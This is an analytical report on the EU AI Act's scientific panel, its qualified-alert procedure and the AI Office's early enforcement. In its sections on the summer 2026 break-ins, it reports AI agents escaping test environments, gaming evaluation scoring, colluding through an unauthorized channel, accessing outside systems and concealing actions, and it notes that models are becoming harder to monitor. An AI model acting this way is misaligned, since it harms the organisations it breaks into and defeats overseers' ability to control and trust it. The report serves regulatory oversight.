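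| Evaluator whom a provider hires | Should be free of the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence | Not part of the panel's declaration system |

SecureBio's position shows how the rules for contractors differ from those for panel members. It helps build the Commission's private tests for biological risks, and Anthropic lists it as one of its evaluators. Working with Anthropic gives SecureBio useful experience with advanced models, but it also means SecureBio has to keep the Commission's test questions from Anthropic.

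A SecureBio scientist could help write a test without meeting the panel's criteria. But the same scientist would have to meet those criteria and be appointed under Article 92 to formally evaluate an Anthropic model on the Commission's behalf. If the scientist did not meet them, the Commission could have its own staff or an independent expert run the test.

If the Commission appoints a panel member for an Article 92 evaluation, it must check whether this would compromise any task the member already has on the panel and, if so, give that task to someone else. Otherwise, the same person might test a model and then advise on whether the test was reliable.

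The AI Office plans to score the qualifications and independence of the evaluators that providers hire. According to the European Commission, experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026, and some asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. Scores can reflect degrees of dependence, whereas the panel's legal test is pass or fail, with recusal for cases in between.

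Evaluators have proposed their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. The letter allows an ordinary evaluation fee, though a panel member with a personal contract for the same work would probably have to give up the contract.

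*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, but said that pooled or government funding would be better. The AI Office already pays its contractors with public money, so the company being tested doesn't control payment for a particular test, although the contractor may still earn money from that company for other work.

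### Does strict independence cost expertise?

The argument against strict rules on ties to AI companies is that they would exclude many of the best advisers. On this view, testers need to see how a model behaves during training and inside the company. Companies control this access, so most people with the relevant experience have worked for an AI company or with its permission. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the need for early access. It argues that tests of finished models could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose earlier in development.

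The first premise is convincing for investigations of such incidents but weaker for much of the panel's other work. A virologist, for example, can judge whether a laboratory study is realistic without having seen a model in training. The second premise has become less true since August 2026, because the Commission can now appoint experts and order a provider to give them access, even if the provider is unwilling. These experts will still need time to gain experience.

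The conclusion also depends on how strict the rule is. Article 10 excludes people with current jobs and contracts but lets former employees join. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason to let former employees join the panel, but a poor reason to let them vote on a company in which they still hold shares.

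Supporters of strict rules reply that a regulator's advisers need the trust of people who disagree about AI. If Hobbhahn helped assess an Anthropic model, Anthropic could object that Apollo works with its competitor. If the panel cleared an OpenAI model, civil society groups could object that Apollo depends on OpenAI for access. Either objection could discredit a sound opinion, and a provider could also raise its objection when challenging a fine.

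The Commission can keep most of the expertise by admitting people with past or indirect ties and excluding them from particular votes. This will earn trust only if outsiders can see these exclusions. Each published opinion could include a short note naming the members who abstained and why, which would take little work and would not normally reveal trade secrets.

### Criticism of the panel's make-up

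Neither industry groups nor civil society organisations appear to have published a substantial attack on the choice of panel members. Earlier criticism by Zenner and the ACM committee concerned the nationality rules. The appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, in June 2026 to advise the Commission on industrial uses of AI caused more controversy, because critics saw a conflict of interest (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*).

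American disputes about evaluators suggest what the panel may face once it criticises a company. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have also attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has drawn many people into work on extreme AI risks. A company that receives an unfavourable opinion would have reason to question the panel members' views on AI risk, while campaigners unhappy with a favourable opinion would be more likely to examine the members' links to the company.

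## Qualified alerts: how the panel can warn of a systemic risk

A qualified alert is a formal, reasoned notice in which the scientific panel warns the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. At least 31 of the 60 members must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to investigate. By early December 2026 there was no public record of any alert. The procedure works much better for models that anyone can download and test than for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders have little evidence about internal models and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them.

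### Grounds and contents

The text in the European Commission's *Article 90* allows an alert when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model:

- poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or
- meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a model with systemic risk

To show a concrete risk, the panel has to describe a particular danger, such as a model that lets moderately skilled criminals break into hospital networks in several countries. A fault in one company's chatbot would probably not be a risk at Union level.

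Classification concerns a model's legal status. A model may match the capabilities of the most advanced models even though its training used relatively little computation. Or its training may have passed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without the provider telling the Commission. Providers must do so within two weeks, according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an overview from the law firm WilmerHale. A panel member could estimate the computation from the model's size and training data and compare it with the provider's figure. Such checks are useful because the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, a point made in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

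"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel does not have to prove that the danger exists or that the provider has broken a rule.

The alert must give a point of contact for the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information that members gathered themselves. Article 90 does not require a particular kind of test or a minimum amount of evidence.

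Even the provider's point of contact can take some work to find. Providers from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, but the Act exempts those that release free and open-source models without systemic risk. For such a model, the panel may have only the name of an account on a download site.

### From a member's concern to the AI Office's decision

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation on the panel, any member can start preparing an alert without a request from the AI Office, although the work is then unpaid. Members can run tests, use published research or hold a hearing. The secretariat must publish a hearing's participants and conclusions, so the provider could learn from them that an alert is being prepared.

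The members then vote, and the regulation requires a majority of all members. The panel may add more detailed steps in its own rules. Those rules can include a silence procedure for voting, and the regulation does not expressly exclude alerts from it. But an alert that passed because 31 members failed to object would carry little weight with the AI Office and even less with a court.

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which must also let it correct, change or withdraw what it has sent. It would make sense to withdraw an alert if, for instance, a second laboratory could not reproduce the test results behind it.

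The AI Office has two weeks to decide, starting from the day it has a complete alert, and it can ask for more information at any time before it decides. Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 March, the office asks for the test logs on 12 March, and the panel supplies them on 22 March. The deadline moves from 15 March to 5 April. The regulation does not limit how often the office may ask for more information.

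By the deadline, the office must either launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act or close the alert. It must inform the AI Board before launching a measure. The secretariat then consults the panel's chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measure.

Alerts will probably remain confidential. The regulation does not list them among the documents that the secretariat must publish, deals with them in a separate chapter, and requires a secure channel for them. One could argue that they count as "opinions or recommendations", which are on the list, because alerting is among the panel's tasks under Article 68.

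Keeping an alert's contents secret at first is reasonable, because a detailed account of, for example, how a model breaks into banks would help criminals. But the Commission could publish the number of alerts every year without that risk.

### What an alert can lead to

After an alert, the Commission "may exercise" its powers to assess the matter. It can request information from the provider under Article 91 or evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also designate the model as having systemic risk under Article 52, which adds the duties in Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk.

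An information request is the most likely first step. The AI Office must consult the Board before an evaluation, and the Board meets only every few months. It met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March, according to Uuk. In urgent cases, the office would need to consult it in writing or call a special meeting.

The Commission can take all of these steps without an alert. What the alert adds is a deadline for deciding whether to do anything.

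A qualified alert does not oblige the Commission to investigate, designate the model or restrict it. The regulation does not require the AI Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert. The office also does not have to tell the Board about an alert it closes, since the duty to inform the Board applies when the office plans to use its powers. A closed alert could therefore remain known only to the panel and the Commission.

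### Other ways to raise a concern

| Notice | Who sends it | What it concerns | What the rules require in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | The panel, with at least 31 votes | A suspected risk at Union level, or a model that may meet the conditions for systemic risk | A decision within two weeks on whether to launch a measure |
| Panel opinion | The panel, under its own voting rules | Any question within its tasks | Publication, unless it would reveal trade secrets or other protected information |
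| Panel's request for information | A rapporteur, with the support of at least 20 members | A provider's documents that the panel needs for a task | A decision within two weeks, with reasons for a refusal |
| Serious-incident report | The provider of a model with systemic risk | An incident and possible ways to correct it | Article 55 sets no deadline for a response |
| Downstream complaint | A company that builds on the model | An alleged breach of the Act | Article 89 sets no deadline for a response |

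Unlike a downstream complaint, an alert does not have to allege a breach of the law. The panel can therefore issue one about a dangerous model even when its provider has followed every rule, as with a careful company whose model falls below the computation threshold.

Providers report serious incidents after they happen, whereas the panel can send an alert before anyone is hurt. The duty to report also depends on how the law defines an incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), co-written by a panel member, Herbosch, argues that OpenAI was required to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, but that similar incidents in future may fall outside the duty. If this is right, alerts could cover some events that providers don't have to report, provided the panel hears of them.

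### Asking the Commission for a provider's documents

Under Article 91(3) of the Act, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. Only the rapporteur for a task may make this request, and a third of the members must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary.

The AI Office has two weeks to decide. If it agrees, it can prepare a formal request, which the Commission sends to the provider. Before seeing the answers, the rapporteur must promise to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how the team will keep them secure. Access is temporary, and the Office can refuse it if it foresees a risk to confidentiality.

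The panel can use this route to prepare an alert, because alerting is one of its tasks. But the Commission appoints rapporteurs, so a member who starts an alert alone may need the Commission's cooperation to collect evidence for a warning it did not request and may not welcome.

Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see the documents, so at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert would have to come from members who had not seen them. This makes a clear written summary important.

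### A released model with strong hacking skills

Suppose a start-up outside the EU releases the weights of a model with 60 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The training took 6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual approximation. This is below the threshold, so the law does not presume systemic risk.

A panel member who studies cyber offence downloads the model and gives it 40 unpublished hacking tasks. It solves 18, while a leading model that already counts as having systemic risk solves 20.

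The success rates are 45% and 50%. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.45 × 0.55/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 27 points worse than the leading model to 17 points better. With 400 tasks and the same success rates, it would run from 12 points worse to 2 points better.

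The smaller test is enough for a reasonable suspicion, since the new model may well be as capable as the leading one. But its result would be weak evidence for a designation, which the company could challenge in court. The member can therefore propose an alert now and leave the larger test to the AI Office, which has more money and staff.

The draft alert should rely on both classification and concrete risk. Classification seems the more obvious ground, but Article 52 refers to designation after an alert about a concrete risk. This wording may never matter, because the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, but citing both grounds avoids an argument over it. To show a concrete risk, the member could describe how the model found and exploited a flaw in a test copy of software that European hospitals use. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules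 and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence among the systemic risks that providers must address.

If 31 members vote for the alert, the AI Office's first job is to repeat the test. It is well placed to do this because the weights are public, and the Office has many cybersecurity specialists in its safety unit and a contractor for this kind of risk. Within the two weeks, it could confirm the main result, inform the Board and begin a formal request to the start-up for its training records and its own safety tests.

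The Commission would then consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include benchmark results and the model's reach in the EU market. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. People who download weights often don't register with the provider, so the start-up might have no useful figures. The case for designation would then have to rest mainly on what the model can do.

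After designation, the start-up would have the extra duties for models with systemic risk. It would also lose the open-source exemption, so it would need a representative in the EU. After six months, it could ask the Commission to reconsider if it had new reasons.

None of this would remove the copies that people had already downloaded. Designation would have more effect on the next version, which the start-up would have to assess before release if it also posed a systemic risk. Speed therefore matters, but the Commission's only deadline in the process is the two weeks for handling the alert. The investigation and designation could take months.

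### A dangerous model that a company uses only internally

Suppose a company has trained a model that is far better at hacking than any model on sale. The company's researchers use it to write code and run experiments, but customers have no access to it. An employee tells a panel member that the model has twice escaped from its test environment.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) uses "internal deployment" to mean that only people within the company that developed a model can use it. Article 90 does not require a model to be on the market, so nothing in its wording stops the panel from voting on an alert about an internally deployed model. But after an alert, the Commission can use its powers only if the Act applies to the model.

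The argument that the Act does not apply starts with Article 2. The version in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", and this company has not placed the model on any market. The Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research, as well as testing and development before release. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say that the research exemption excludes testing from the law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape during tests.

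There is also support for the opposite view, that the Act covers internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, identifies four readings of Article 2 that would bring internal deployment within the law and tests them against the research exemptions. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act does not apply to what they keep in-house. The Commission has said that the exemption for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk.

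The case for applying the Act is fairly strong if the company plans to sell the model later, because under the Commission's 2025 guidelines a model's life begins with its main training run. The case is also reasonable if the model helps to run a service for European customers. It is weakest if the company built the model for research and never intends to release it.

That last kind of model can still do harm outside the company. Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. A narrow reading of the Act would leave such models out.

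The panel could partly avoid the problem by sending an alert about one of the company's released models. If that model came from the same training run, or if the company tested it in the same insecure environment, the escapes would be relevant to its risks. The Commission could then ask how the company contains its models, but it would have more trouble ordering changes to the internal model.

Article 90 probably covers an internal model that the company intends to release or uses to serve customers in the EU. It may well not cover a pure research model. The EU courts have not settled this yet, and an alert about such a model could lead to a case that settles it.

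### Whether outsiders can find enough evidence

Panel members can test an open-weight model thoroughly and let other members check the result. The panel can also send an alert based on early results, because the standard of suspicion is low.

Panel members see only what an ordinary customer sees when a model is available only through an API. The model may refuse to attempt a hacking task that it could complete, and the provider may close the account of someone who keeps trying. A reassuring result may therefore show only that the safeguards worked that day, though a worrying one is still informative. Article 91(3) could partly make up for this limited access by giving a rapporteur the provider's own results.

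To learn about an internal model, the panel depends on leaks, published incident reports and people with special access. An employee's tip might justify a request for documents, although the company would surely dispute it. Members whose organisations test models inside AI companies may be best placed to notice a problem, but they may have promised confidentiality, and they might have to stay out of the vote because of their ties to those companies. Neither the Act nor the implementing regulation provides a way for embedded evaluators to pass their findings to the panel.

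Outsiders are better at interpreting an incident once it is public. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body established by the UN General Assembly, announced an assessment of the Hugging Face break-in about two months after it happened (*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Its experts concluded that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. They also warned that current training methods can lead agents to hide their actions.

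An analysis of that quality would easily meet the standard for an alert, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN body, is also on the EU panel. But the analysis came after OpenAI had disclosed the incident, when the AI Office already knew about it. It is good evidence that independent experts can explain a known failure, but finding an unknown one inside a company is much harder, and the alert procedure does not make it easier.

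The procedure is therefore most useful for models the AI Office is least likely to be watching. Its staff will naturally concentrate on the largest companies, whose models already count as having systemic risk. The panel's sixty specialists, who test new models in their own work, may be quicker to spot an unusually capable model from a small developer.

### Whether a warning is useful if the Commission may ignore it

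There are good reasons to leave the decision with the Commission. An investigation takes a provider's time and money, and the panel could be wrong. If 31 outside experts could force an investigation, they would in effect decide how the AI Office used its limited staff. EU law also restricts how much discretion the Commission can give outside bodies.

An alert would still be awkward to ignore. If the model later caused serious harm, the European Parliament would want to know why the Commission had dismissed a warning from most of its own panel. Officials can foresee that question, so they are likely to give an alert more attention than an email from a concerned academic.

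This pressure works only if someone outside the Commission can learn that the alert existed. Members must keep confidential information secret and can be dismissed for revealing it. After an alert is closed, they could write an ordinary opinion on the same risk, which the secretariat would have to publish unless an exception applied. But this would be slow for an urgent warning, and the Commission could invoke the EU's "strategic interests" to keep the opinion secret too.

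The EU has a better model in financial regulation. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the financial system, can issue recommendations to governments and regulators. Recipients may decline to follow a recommendation, but they must justify their inaction. Applying the same rule to alerts would leave the Commission free to decide, while making it harder to refuse to act on an alert without careful thought.

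The change would be small, because the AI Office already has to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a provider's documents, and it must report regularly to the Board on those requests. There seems to be little reason for it to give the panel less of an explanation when it closes a warning about a dangerous model.

### No alert on the public record

In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission would rely on qualified alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. But the panel did not exist for the first ten months of that period, so nobody could send an alert.

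No alert appears in the public record for the panel's first six months. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, describes alerting as a core responsibility but lists no alerts. The Commission's account of the meeting on 23 November mentions none, and neither does Uuk's newsletter of the following day. It is unclear whether the secretariat must publish alerts, so the panel could have issued one confidentially.

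The panel's known contribution to enforcement is supplying questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission describes the requests as the office's own and does not say that the panel asked for them under Article 91(3). The office already knew about the incidents that prompted them, so it did not need an alert to send them.

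## What the office and the panel have done since enforcement began

By early December 2026, the AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 AI companies, according to one report. It was also assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. Members of the scientific panel had contributed some of the questions. The Commission had not announced a completed model evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine, so the office's ability to question companies is much better documented than its ability to test models.

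### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests on 29 August. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that they went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission has not published a full list.

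Constantin reported that Virkkunen described the recipients as providers of the most advanced models around the world. Thirty recipients is surprisingly many for that description. Mätzler's account may explain this, because providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, while other recipients apparently got only the basic set. The office may therefore have used the requests partly to find out which companies had models in the highest category.

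The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the office asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. These are sensible topics for a first round. For example, an agent that can leave its test environment may find the answers online, which would make its score nearly meaningless. A company that keeps poor records of how customers use its model cannot tell how often its safeguards fail.

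The choice of topics shows that someone at the office knows what to ask about, but the exact wording of the questions matters more, and the Commission has not published it. A provider can just answer "yes" if asked whether its test environment is secure. It would have a harder time avoiding specifics if the office asked which network connections the agents could open, who read the logs and how long a past breach had gone unnoticed.

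Each request must state a deadline, but the Commission does not appear to have announced any of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies answered on time.

The office called the document a "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, companies do not have to answer a "simple request", although the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer. Article 101 of the AI Act also allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. Mätzler warns that the document was less simple than its title suggested, and that the office now expects providers to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

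The office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The whistleblower tool could be especially useful for learning about models that a company uses only internally. Employees can use it to report directly to the AI Office, whereas a tip to a panel member would need 31 votes to become a formal alert.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

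In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation.

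OpenAI disclosed the breach that month and published a longer report on 26 August, two days after the AI Office's first requests. According to Huxiu, the report described several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend). Huxiu also says OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communication between agents in May but let training continue.

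Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Huxiu also mentions a breach by Muse Spark, a Meta model. In its public statements about its questions on these incidents, the Commission names only OpenAI and Anthropic.

The incidents are commonly described as a loss of control. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines this as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach gives two explanations, which call for different expertise. The immediate one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity. A good security engineer could investigate that by checking the network settings, the passwords the agents could reach and the alarms that should have gone off.

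The UN experts consider the other explanation more serious. Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. To investigate this, the AI Office would need people who understand how developers reward a model during training and can tell whether a change in training has removed the behaviour or only taught the model to hide it. The AI Safety unit's known strength is in cybersecurity, so the panel could add most by providing this expertise.

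### The special meeting and the panel's questions

The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission lists the subjects as the loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people, or software they use, can tell what a model is doing and why, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build better ones, which then do the same.

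On the day of the meeting, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is slight evidence of technical capacity, because somebody had to read the documents and recognise what was missing.

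In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk.

The European Commission says the panel contributed questions to the requests since the special meeting. Its description of those requests closely matches the one in Rapporteur, so the panel's questions probably went into this later round. Because the Commission has not identified which questions came from panel members, it is impossible to say how much they improved on what the office's staff would have asked alone.

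The companies had to report every containment breach by their models, including any they had not made public. But a count alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose a company found no breaches in 300 test runs. The true rate could still be about 1% per run, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no breach in 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the company then carried out 10,000 runs a month, it could expect about 100 breaches a month.

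The count also depends on how many breaches the company notices. If its monitoring detects 80% of them, eight reported breaches correspond to about ten real ones. If newer models are harder to monitor and the share falls to 20%, the same eight correspond to about 40. A company could report fewer incidents than the year before because its monitoring had got worse. The question about monitorability shows the most technical understanding of any on the public list, because the office needs its answer to interpret the answers to the others.

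The AI Office presented its view of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Advisory Forum on 16 November, and the AI Board discussed the same subjects two days later, according to Uuk and the European Commission. On 23 November, the office updated the scientific panel on its first enforcement actions.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Euronews presents two incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Because both incidents happened during testing, the case against the companies may fail on legal grounds, however good the technical work is.

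The narrow reading relies on the Act's exclusion of models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu adds that a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market, and that OpenAI was still testing its model internally and did not intend to release it. On this reading, OpenAI never had a duty under the Act to evaluate that model or report what it did.

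Huxiu treats this as a flaw in the Act, whose drafters had a finished, unchanging model in mind. It contrasts the Act with newer American state laws, such as an Illinois law that explicitly covers model development.

The broad reading concerns the company's conduct rather than the status of one model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in the EU, and the Act requires them to assess the risks of those models. If they test their commercial models in the same insecure environments, or rely on the same monitoring, the escapes show a weakness in the required assessments.

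Commissioner Virkkunen publicly took the Commission's side of this argument on the day of the special meeting, saying that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

The narrow reading is weaker for a model that was already on the market when it was tested, because the exclusion applies only before a model goes on the market. Euronews described the Anthropic model only as recent, so its release date could matter a great deal.

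The Commission's questions fit the broad reading. It asked what the companies have changed in their risk assessment, and those procedures also apply to commercial models. Its question about effects in the EU also matters, because the Act is concerned with risks to the Union. An open letter that Uuk summarises states as fact that AI systems attacked European IT systems in these incidents. The Commission was still asking the companies about this in November, so it may not yet have had the evidence to make the same claim.

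Technical staff will have to help settle the legal question. If OpenAI argued that its research model was separate from anything on sale, someone would have to compare the training records of the research model and the commercial one, work out how much training they shared, and judge whether the dangerous behaviour could have come from the shared part. A lawyer could not do that alone, and it is harder than writing the question.

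### Access to the strongest models

Mythos's hacking skills are also the reason for the dispute over access to the model, which Anthropic initially withheld from general release. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the commissioner said that advanced AI can create a working cyberattack tool in minutes or hours. Knowledge of a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market.

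The commissioner also said that the Commission had responded immediately and contacted AI providers, among others. That does not show that anyone in the EU institutions could test Mythos. It is still unclear whether ENISA got access to the model, and on what terms. IAPP reported that OpenAI did give the Commission access to a new model.

ENISA and the AI Office would need access for different purposes, so giving ENISA an account would not meet the AI Office's needs. ENISA helps governments and EU bodies defend their networks, so it would want to use a model like Mythos to find flaws before criminals do. An ordinary account with the safeguards turned down might be enough for that. The AI Office has to judge whether the provider has assessed the model's risks properly, which could require earlier versions of the model, the logs of the provider's own tests and a way to run the model without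 the provider watching.

Any access the EU obtained before August 2026 depended on the company's agreement. A voluntary arrangement can be quick and may be enough for a first look, but the company can choose which version it provides and for how long. The Commission can now order access, but it has not announced an order for Mythos or any other model.

The JRC and ENISA's tests of open-weight models cannot show how well the office would handle a closed model, where getting suitable access is a large part of the work.

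### Published work on testing methods

The best public evidence of the staff's scientific ability is the article in *Science* on proportionality in AI risk evaluations. Nine of its authors work at the AI Office and two at the Joint Research Centre. They include Brauner, Grosse-Holz and Massarelli. Their collaboration grew out of a workshop the office held in April 2025.

Proportionality is a principle of EU law under which a public authority may not impose a greater burden than its purpose justifies. Courts apply it in three steps, and the article turns each of them into a criterion for evaluating AI models:

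- Suitability: does the evaluation provide enough information about a particular risk?
- Necessity: is there a less intrusive or less expensive evaluation that provides comparable information?
- Balancing: is the information worth the burden?

The second step depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory techniques. It could use written questions, which take a day, or a study with 200 participants, which takes three months. The questions reveal much less about what people can do at a laboratory bench, so they are not a real alternative, and the provider could not show that the study is unnecessary just by pointing out that the questions are less burdensome. The office would still have to show in the balancing step that the extra information justified three months of work.

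If a second study could produce equally reliable results with 100 participants, the provider would have a much stronger objection. The office could answer it only if it knew how the two designs compared. The article therefore recommends that researchers who develop evaluations document how informative and how burdensome each one is compared with others. The office could follow this advice by requiring its contractors to report both for every test they deliver.

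The article appeared in February 2026, almost six months before the enforcement powers began, and its authors wrote in a personal capacity. It shows that the office employs people who can contribute to research on evaluation and connect it to the law, but not that they have carried out an evaluation under the Act or that the Commission will follow their method.

The office's work on external evaluators is closer to everyday supervision. At the July 2026 workshop, experts raised concerns about the office's scoring proposal. The office replied in a report, which the European Commission published on 21 October, giving its current views and noting that they may change as the field develops.

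This work should help with the requests for information, since external evaluation was one of their three topics. If a provider answers that an independent company tested its model, the office can use a scoring system to ask how much of the evaluator's income came from the provider and whether its staff had the right expertise, and to treat such answers consistently. In the European Commission's call for the January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, the office also asks how to take account of work that evaluators cannot publish because of confidentiality agreements.

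Less is public about the office's technical meetings with companies that have signed the Code of Practice. Mätzler, who had represented providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. This suggests regular contact, but the description would fit both a friendly meeting about paperwork and a detailed discussion of a model's test results. The *Science* article and the workshop report are better evidence because other specialists can check them for mistakes.

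### The steps still missing from the public record

| Enforcement step | Public record on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information | First sent on 24 August; replies from OpenAI and Anthropic under assessment |
| Formal proceedings | Not opened; reportedly in preparation against both companies |
| Model evaluation under Article 92 | None announced |
| Corrective measure or binding commitments | None announced |
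| Fine | None announced |

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Given that statement, the office has probably not carried out a confidential evaluation of either company's models over these incidents. It could have begun evaluating another provider's models, since neither the Act nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to announce an evaluation when it begins.

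Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission thought the replies, or gaps in them, justified a full investigation, not that either company had broken the law. The office's specialists would then have to establish for themselves how the agents escaped and whether the companies' changes would prevent another escape. Their findings would have to hold up on appeal against companies with far more engineers.

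## The argument that the office has too little technical capacity

Critics say the AI Office has too few specialists to check what AI companies tell it. They are probably right about testing. By a rough calculation, the staff can read the safety documents for every important new model; even with contractors, however, they can thoroughly test only about a tenth of the combinations of model and risk. More specialists would raise that share, but they could not settle whether the AI Act covers models under test.

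The critics' argument has four steps:

1. To supervise providers, the office must check their claims as well as read them.
2. Checking takes a minimum number of specialists, enough computing power and access to the models.
3. The office has less than this minimum.
4. Contractors and the scientific panel do not make up the difference.

### Checking claims or only reading them

In November 2026, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter on AI safety. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computation a company used and how its model performed in evaluations.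 They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

The computation figures that providers report illustrate the critics' concern. A provider that reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations is just below the threshold for systemic risk and avoids the strictest duties. The office's staff can't tell from that number alone whether the provider left out a stage of training.

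In its defence, the Commission argues that the law rightly puts the work on companies. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insists the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks, under threat of huge fines or even bans. The Code of Practice takes the same approach. It is reasonable because a provider knows its own model best, already has the computing power, and should pay to make its own product safe.

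Medicines regulators also rely on companies, which run and pay for their own clinical trials. But reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration often reanalyse individual patient data instead of accepting the company's summary. The AI Office could similarly request the full logs of a provider's tests and recalculate the results. McNeil reports that the Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation. Both methods provide a check on the company and are much cheaper than repeating the tests.

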